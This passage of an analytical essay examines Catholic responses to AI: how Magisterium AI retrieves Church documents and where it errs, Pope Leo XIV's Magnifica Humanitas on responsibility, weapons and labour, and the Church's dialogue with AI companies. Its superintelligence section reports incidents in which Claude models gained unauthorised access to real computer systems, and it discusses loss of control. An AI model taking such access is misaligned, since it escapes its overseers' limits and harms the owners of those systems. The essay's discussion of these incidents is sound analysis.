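The objection that chatbots make mistakes gets weaker as models become more accurate. If it were the only objection, a sufficiently accurate chatbot would deserve the trust that Baggot wants people to withhold. His description of spiritual directors offers a better argument, because they pray for the people they guide and can suffer with them, and greater accuracy would bring a chatbot no closer to doing either. *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that people who put AI in God's place end up enslaved to their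 own work (paragraph 105), which would apply even if the AI never made mistakes.

### How Magisterium AI works

Sanders's company, Longbeard, launched Magisterium AI in July 2023. Its app store description mentions a "vector database" of more than 28,000 Church documents. Such a database stores passages as lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software also converts a user's question into numbers and finds the passages closest to it. A language model then uses these passages to write an answer with citations. When Sanders asked about Islam at the 2024 forum in Rome, the answer included links to six Church documents, according to Catholic News Service.

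Baggot calls Magisterium AI a "digital librarian". He told On Point that visitors to the Vatican website see a long list of Latin titles and do not know where to start. Magisterium AI gives them a brief summary and points them to particular documents and paragraphs, which he wants them to read themselves. He took his own questions about the faith to the internet before he became a Catholic.

The comparison with a librarian describes the product better than its name does. "Magisterium" means the Church's teaching authority, but the database also includes theologians and other scholars who have no such authority. Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, defends the mixture because official documents do not answer every question. He wants the system to give more weight to recent and authoritative texts, and to identify when an old text expresses a truth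 in outdated words. Ang, a theologian in Rome, is not wholly independent either. Longbeard gave him confidential material, and he thanks Baggot and Sanders for their comments.

Ang put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI and its rivals, and on the whole preferred its answers to ChatGPT's. One question was about medieval popes who had allowed abbots, who were priests but not bishops, to ordain. Magisterium AI gave a plausible historical explanation but cited only the Code of Canon Law. Ang also told it to discuss blessings without using *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 declaration on the subject, but it cited the declaration anyway. Ang was the only judge and tested models from early 2025, so his preference is weak evidence of how accurate the system is now.

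### Errors in a religious voice

Baggot called Magisterium AI "much less prone" to false or misleading answers than general chatbots, in a news story that Hot Air's *Hey Catholics* (2023) reposted. He was more careful than the philosopher Fr. Philip Larrey, who promised that the chatbot is "never going to give you a wrong or false answer", according to ChurchLeaders' *Artificial Intelligence Program Poised To Shake up Catholic Education, Doctrine*.

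His caution was wise, given some of Magisterium AI's answers. In 2024, when the Catholic News Service asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, it answered "no", although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to decide when such a blessing was appropriate. In 2023, it explained the ban on women priests to one user with a passage attributed to Aquinas about women's "state of subjection", an answer the developers have since corrected. According to a Religion News Service commentary, the system also wrongly applies Pope Francis's statements about women priests to women deacons, and so presents an open question as settled.

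In each of these cases, the system could go wrong without inventing a document, by relying on a real one that was out of date or about something else. A citation does not protect a reader who cannot tell. Sanders advised users to talk to a human being if an answer seems imperfect. But Baggot writes in his article that people exploring an unfamiliar subject find false answers hard to recognise, so this advice is not enough for a beginner in Catholicism.

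A human persona makes matters worse. *Electric Priest*, in The Lamp, recounts how Catholic Answers created a chatbot priest called "Father Justin" and later turned it into "Justin", a "virtual apologist" in a blue blazer. Ang considers a feature that would let users converse with imitations of the saints, though he lists several cautions. In *Beware the Benedict Bot*, Prassas (2026) responds to Benedict AI, a model trained on the writings of Benedict XVI. He accepts that it does not impersonate the late pope, but he asks whether imitating the dead amounts to necromancy and warns that doctrinal errors by AI can endanger souls.

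Baggot is less severe about chatbots of the dead. He thinks they can help people remember someone, as long as users know they are not talking to that person, but he worries that such a chatbot could say things the dead person would never have agreed to. A chatbot imitating a saint would run that risk with every answer. Unlike a chatbot that acts as a librarian, it would also need the false personal history that Baggot tells designers to leave out.

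### Prayer, dependence and the limits of the librarian

At a symposium on AI in the Diocese of Calgary, several people worried that Catholics would ask Magisterium AI to write a prayer instead of praying from the heart. Baggot told The Catholic Register (2026) that this is "certainly a concern". He hopes the spiritual writers in the database will lead people to speak to God themselves. He also cited John of the Cross's warning about learned readers who neglect virtue, and spoke of a "spiritual gluttony" for more and more information.

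In *The Dark Night*, John calls the craving for books and advice spiritual avarice, and praying because one enjoys the feelings it gives spiritual gluttony. An endless library can encourage avarice, while a chatbot that consoles its users can encourage gluttony. The worry about borrowed prayers is easier to answer. Catholics have always prayed in other people's words, beginning with the Psalms, so someone who asks a chatbot for a prayer and then prays it has not obviously lost anything.

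On dependence, Baggot says that he and his colleagues talk a great deal about "off-ramping", which means leading people from the documents into a living community. "We don't want people to be spending their days on Magisterium AI", he told the newspaper, and he admitted that getting them to leave will always be hard. Longbeard's figures, which Ang reports, are mildly reassuring. By late April 2025, about 510,000 users had sent some 2.06 million prompts, or roughly four each. Even with that average, a small number of people could be using it very heavily. The figures also don't show how many people went on to speak to a priest or visit a parish, which is the result Baggot hopes for.

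Users' questions pose the biggest challenge to the idea of the system as a librarian. People ask it about pornography, anger, guilt and moral failure, according to Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. Sanders refuses to make the system sound like a priest, because too much emotional responsiveness could lead it to replace human relationships. In a November 2026 interview with Shiner (2026), *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, he named false affection as one of the three main problems that AI poses for the Church. The interview appeared in Crux, which Longbeard has long sponsored.

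In 2024, Baggot recommended Magisterium AI as "a kind of safe space" for questions people would never raise with friends or family. AI companions attract people for the same reason. In his article, he warns that a child may start by asking an AI tutor about a novel and end by confiding in it. An adult could move just as easily from asking about the doctrine of confession to discussing their own sins.

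The distinction between librarian and companion is therefore clearer in the chatbot's design than in its use. Longbeard can decide that its chatbot will not flatter people, claim to love them or imitate a priest, and these choices matter, but it cannot control what a lonely person types. The outcome then depends on whether the answer directs that person to someone who can help, and whether they go. Longbeard could check this by testing the system with personal questions and asking regular users some months later whether they had found a parish or only kept using the chatbot.

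## Magnifica Humanitas: who answers for what AI does

Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, and Baggot explained it soon afterwards on American radio and at the Council on Foreign Relations webinar. When an AI system does harm, the people who designed it, used it or permitted it can each blame the others or the machine. Baggot wants all of them to answer for their own part.

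Leo XIV frames the encyclical with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel planned their tower without God and imposed uniformity on everyone, whereas Nehemiah had the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls together. Baggot told On Point that a small elite could build AI the way Babel was built, for power or profit. He also worries that people are starting to write like language models, many of which draw disproportionately on a few cultures.

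Baggot says the pope declines to define AI in detail in paragraph 99 because the technology would soon make the definition outdated. That should help the encyclical last, but it is less helpful to legislators, who have to define AI before regulating it.

### What "disarming" AI means

At the presentation, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be "disarmed", a strong word he chose to attract attention. He explained that this meant freeing AI from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared AI to nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and recalled the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament.

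"Disarming" AI covers more than weapons. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), the pope had heard troubling accounts of autonomous weapons that people can hardly control, and of algorithms that block access to health care and jobs based on prejudiced data. Kim Daniels, the webinar's moderator, understood disarming to include ending the "race mentality" in AI development.

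The nuclear comparison is limited because a government can dismantle a warhead and keep a power station, whereas the same language model might summarise a patient's notes for a nurse and intelligence reports for an army. Disarming AI therefore has to mean restricting how people use it and easing competition between its developers. Leo XIV's phrase sets a goal but provides no test for when it has been achieved.

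The Vatican later hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo in response to the encyclical. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist who attended, told the Council on Foreign Relations webinar that the assembly's final declaration calls for a ban on the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command and control. The participants disagreed about whether to seek to abolish nuclear weapons or to reduce the risk of their use.

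### Developers and users

In Baggot's paraphrase of paragraph 111, people who develop AI wisely take part in the Creator's work, and every design decision implies a view of the person. For example, the designers of a companion app that makes it hard to say goodbye have decided to treat lonely people as a source of revenue. Baggot recalls a similar message from the pope to the Builders AI Forum, a group of some 200 Catholics who develop, use or invest in AI. He took it to mean that their work could be a vocation to serve others.

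Remarks by Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at the presentation, complicate this view. Olah (2026) says in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* that AI models "are grown" and remain partly mysterious even to those who train them. If so, some of a model's behaviour reflects no decision about the person, because nobody chose it. But developers still choose how to test a model and whether to release it, and those choices are enough to make them responsible.

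Individual engineers may have less choice. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the webinar that some companies encourage employees to raise ethical problems while others suppress such thinking. An engineer at one of the latter may feel called to serve but have very little say in what the company sells.

Users have their own temptation to hand tasks to AI, such as a student's essay or an officer's decision to attack, which Baggot calls outsourcing. He told the Future of Life Institute that people do this because they believe machines are more rational and objective than they are, and that in war outsourcing is a way of trying to escape moral responsibility. He wants "weak frail limited human beings to take full responsibility for their decisions".

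A person can take advice and still be responsible for the decision. A pilot who trusts an instrument in fog still answers for the landing. This is harder to say of an official who has to approve hundreds of a system's recommendations every day. She is formally responsible, but she has no time to judge any of them, and her employer may want her there mainly as someone to blame.

### Autonomous weapons

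Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Baggot thinks they make it unclear who is responsible, which makes abuses difficult or impossible to correct. A court can question a soldier who shoots a civilian and the officer who gave the order. But if an autonomous drone shoots the civilian, the officer may blame the manufacturer, whose programmers may not know why the drone fired.

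A government could close part of this gap by making commanders legally responsible for whatever their weapons do, and it would then know whom to punish. It might still not know what to repair, so Baggot's point about correcting abuses would stand.

He also argues that such weapons make it easier to start a war and harder to feel its effects. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 199 that technology for attacking people without seeing their faces "lowers the moral threshold of the conflict", and Baggot fears that war could become a kind of video game. He responds to the argument that autonomous weapons would save soldiers' lives by saying that they often save lives only on the side that owns them, which weakens that side's reasons for seeking peace.

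He offers no evidence that governments have behaved this way, although they have an obvious incentive to. The argument also applies to long-range missiles and remotely piloted drones, which people control. Keeping people involved in the decision would make responsibility clearer, but it would not bring the attacker any closer to the victim.

A human decision can still be a bad one. According to Dumbacher, the American and Chinese presidents have reaffirmed that only a human being may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. She worries more about the steps before a launch, when false images or audio could persuade a leader that an attack was under way. A president who ordered a strike on that basis would still be fully responsible for it, despite having been deceived. Her proposals include giving intelligence officers more time to check information and requiring the president to confer with congressional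 leaders before a first strike.

### Judging people by past patterns

Baggot also worries about AI systems that help decide whom a company hires or fires, who can borrow money, and which offenders seem capable of reform. The systems look for patterns in a person's past, or in the behaviour of people from similar groups. He says relying on these patterns can take away a person's chance to change.

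Engineers might be able to correct the prejudiced data that Leo XIV complains about, but Baggot's objection would still apply. Even an accurate forecast is based on how people with similar records have behaved, and the prisoner before the parole board may be an exception.

Taken strictly, though, the objection would also apply to the board, since human officials judge people by their past too and have prejudices of their own. But they can offer a hearing, in which a prisoner explains what has changed and may persuade someone. This suggests that institutions should give reasons for an automated refusal and let people appeal to someone with the power to overturn it. An appeal to the overworked official who approves every recommendation would do very little good.

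### Embryo selection

Baggot's most concrete example comes from fertility treatment. A clinic using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces many embryos, and AI helps to screen them quickly. Companies estimate each embryo's risk of certain diseases, but also traits such as height, muscle strength, IQ and eye colour. The parents choose, and the clinic may freeze or destroy the embryos they reject.

Paragraph 117 reminded Baggot of embryo screening, though the connection is his own. As he summarises it, the pope warns there that people under pressure to optimise can sacrifice actual human beings to their vision of humanity's future.

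The company decides which traits to score, the software ranks the embryos, the parents take one near the top of the list, and the clinic deals with the rest, so nobody has to decide that a particular embryo should be destroyed. On Baggot's principles, every human participant shares responsibility. The company has a large part of it because, by offering a score for IQ, it has already taken a view of what makes one child preferable to another.

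The strength of the example depends mostly on the status of the embryo. In Catholic teaching, an embryo has the same dignity as any other human being, so it is wrong to discard one for a low score, whether the score concerns eye colour or a fatal disease. Many people who use IVF do not believe this, and see a great difference between sparing a child a fatal illness and selecting for height.

The Catholic objection does not depend on AI either. The Church rejects IVF altogether, and clinics were screening embryos for genetic disease long before today's AI systems. AI makes it practical to screen more embryos for more traits, which increases the pressure on parents to screen.

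Part of the worry is that parents may see their child as a failed purchase, because the scores are only probabilities and a child chosen for intelligence may turn out quite ordinary. Someone who thinks embryos have no rights could still object to that attitude.

Baggot sees the same mentality at the end of life. He says the Sarco pod, a device for assisted suicide, now uses AI to assess whether a person has the mental capacity to choose death. He expects the criteria to depend on whether people think they can still pursue meaningful activities, which would obscure the worth they have regardless. But a capacity assessment is supposed to establish whether someone understands a decision and can make it, not whether their life is worth living. His simpler objection, that people should not let a machine mediate such a decision, is more persuasive.

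### The workers behind AI

Baggot also considers the workers AI depends on. Miners extract rare earth minerals in dangerous conditions. Other workers spend long hours labelling extreme violence and sexual abuse so that the public does not have to see it, which leaves some of them traumatised.

Leo XIV discusses such work at the end of chapter four, among new forms of slavery and colonisation. According to Baggot, the pope first asks forgiveness for members of the Church who compromised with slavery in the past because it seemed economically necessary or convenient. Baggot thinks the same excuse is made today when companies exploit some people to make their language models smoother for others to use. He admitted to the webinar that he forgets these workers himself. He and another person had been discussing how to stop students from outsourcing their essays when they paused to consider what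 the pope was asking them to notice.

A technology company chooses its suppliers and contractors and can find out what they pay and how they treat people, so the opacity of algorithms does not obscure its responsibility here. The word "slavery" fits forced labour in a mine better than a paid data-labelling job that the worker may leave, although someone with no other way to feed a family is not very free to leave.

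Baggot approves of automating dangerous work, and content moderation looks like a good candidate, since software that recognised abusive material could spare people from looking at it. But developers usually need people to label a lot of that material first.

### Principles, laws and the precedent of 1891

Baggot leaves the choice of laws to politicians. He told On Point that the Church supplies criteria such as human dignity, solidarity and the universal destination of goods (the teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everyone). Each society then works out how to apply these criteria. Green described the same division of labour at the webinar, but added that the encyclical also makes concrete recommendations, such as protecting children from AI.

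Baggot sees a role for regulation but says that "no amount of regulation will work" if people have an impoverished view of the person, for instance as data to extract or as an instrument of a collective. That claim is too strong. American and Chinese leaders hardly share a philosophy of the person, yet they agreed about nuclear launches, partly because both countries already had the policy they agreed on, according to Dumbacher. The independent audits that Baggot wants for AI companions could also protect a child whatever the auditor believes about the soul. It would be more defensible to say that legislators with a poor view of the person tend to write poor laws.

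On Point's host, Meghna Chakrabarti, objected that Leo XIII had made a similar argument in *Rerum Novarum*, yet rampant inequality persisted. She suggested that the Second World War did more than the encyclical to reduce it. Baggot did not dispute the history, but answered that the pope offers a vision and a framework, and tries to empower those with political responsibility to make the proper choices.

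His answer explains how an encyclical can fail without being wrong, but gives little reason to expect more success this time. Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* had somewhat more influence than the objection implies. Catholic trade unions and political parties in Europe drew on it, and the American priest John A. Ryan used it to argue for minimum wage laws. In those cases the principles took effect through organised workers and legislation, which is a reason to give regulation a larger role than Baggot does.

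David Barstow, of the World Council of Churches' working group on AI, raised the same doubt at the webinar. He read out a criticism that Claude had written in the style of Martin Luther, including the prediction that "princes and merchants may nod politely and change nothing". Baggot declined to speak for Luther. He said that influential people in the technology industry were taking the encyclical seriously, but that its impact was hard to tell.

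### Dialogue with AI companies

At the Vatican, Olah told the pope that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the need to make money, the need to stay at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and the older pressures of pride and ambition. Because these incentives influence even sincere people, he asked for informed critics outside the companies and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

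Having a founder say this beside a pope does Anthropic's reputation no harm, but the admission is still significant. It also complicates Baggot's emphasis on developers' view of the person, because a developer may believe in the dignity of every user and still release a product too early because a competitor is about to release one. Green made a similar point about start-ups, which have to survive each quarter, and said that the decision often "just comes down to the bottom line".

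Baggot prefers dialogue to blame. He thinks Leo XIII wanted labour and capital to move from conflict to collaboration, and that Leo XIV likewise challenges powerful companies to take more responsibility without demonising them. He told The Catholic Register that there are "good, upright people" in the major technology companies who are looking for guidance, and that he wants Catholic engineers and politicians to shape the decisions too.

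When he spoke to On Point, he was about to join a panel in Silicon Valley with Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's dialogue with religious and other wisdom traditions. The Bishop of San Jose's 6 June event on the encyclical drew well over 300 people, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo, come to Silicon Valley* (2026).

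The Church began talking with technology companies long before the encyclical. The Minerva Dialogues, which bring Church leaders together with executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn, date back nearly a decade, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Fr. Brendan McGuire, a California pastor and former technology executive, defends talking even to companies that some people regard as the enemy. In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), he said they are "building our future with or without us".

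McGuire's work is also part of the best evidence that dialogue can influence a company's decisions. Anthropic approached the Vatican for ethical guidance in 2024, according to Catholic World Report's *Magnifica Humanitas seen deepening Church-tech ties, former Silicon Valley exec says*. McGuire helped shape Claude's Constitution, the 23,000-word document that governs how Claude reasons, Spirit FM reported. Measuring his influence would require knowing which passages he changed and whether those changes affected Claude's behavior. Anthropic also asked for the advice, so its example is weak evidence of how dialogue would affect companies that have not.

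Álvarez Cuadrado (2026) notes in *Pope Leo presents Magnifica Humanitas* that Anthropic has been in dispute with the Trump administration for refusing to let its technology be used for certain military purposes. Baggot would presumably welcome that restraint. But the refusal supports the case for dialogue only if the Church's conversations contributed to it, and there is no evidence that they did.

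KQED (2026) described Silicon Valley leaders more broadly as apparently sceptical of the pope's guidance, and Green called companies' willingness to listen "highly variable". Baggot's conversations with people at the leading AI companies have pleasantly surprised him, though those who agree to discuss ethics with a priest are likely to be the most receptive. Dialogue can help such people see a problem, but if Olah is right about the incentives, they will also need someone outside the company with the power to make it act, which an adviser lacks.

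### Superintelligence

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gus Docker asked Baggot about uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI that is more intelligent than any single person and does not share human preferences. Baggot called it an important concern. He thinks people could lose control of a system even if it were not conscious, and that its lack of a conscience would make it harder to restrain. It might pursue goals that its developers had partly programmed, with consequences they did not anticipate.

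He expects any loss of control to come gradually, as people hand over one responsibility after another. He would not guess how long that might take or exactly what it would look like.

Events since then support his view that consciousness is irrelevant. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One can call these failures of control without knowing whether Claude has experiences. The incidents fit less well with his account of people gradually handing over control, because nobody had given the models this access. Human oversight of important decisions would not be enough to prevent such access, and developers also need technical means of keeping a system within its limits.

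Baggot is convinced that AI systems have no inner life. Olah was less certain at the Vatican. He said his research team finds internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he does not know what this means. Baggot's argument about control would still hold if AI systems did have an inner life, but he would then have to ask what people owe them.

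Docker also quoted Ray Kurzweil's half-serious answer to the question of whether God exists, "not yet". Baggot replied that a created creator is a contradiction, since God is by definition uncaused. People would really be making an idol, something they built themselves and treat as their absolute point of reference. Baggot drew on Ludwig Feuerbach, the nineteenth-century critic of religion, who held that people project their ideals onto God. He said the builders of a god-like AI would project their defects and biases onto it as well. Anyone who obeyed it would be acting on other people's mistakes, and no one would be left to answer for them.

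Baggot had less to offer on the competition that drives AI development. Docker described a race in which everyone adopts a technology nobody wants in order to keep up. Baggot said he had no magic solution and recommended cultivating the human skills that AI cannot replace. That is reasonable advice for a doctor or a restaurant owner, but it would not slow a company racing to build a more powerful model.

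The webinar's last question was about *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development and postpone superintelligence until 2040. Time was running out, so Daniels asked only Dumbacher, and Baggot did not answer. Baggot had told the Future of Life Institute that AI tools are sometimes "launched prematurely", faster than people can reflect on them prudently. That is a reason to slow down, but it does not settle whether governments should agree to enforce a delay.
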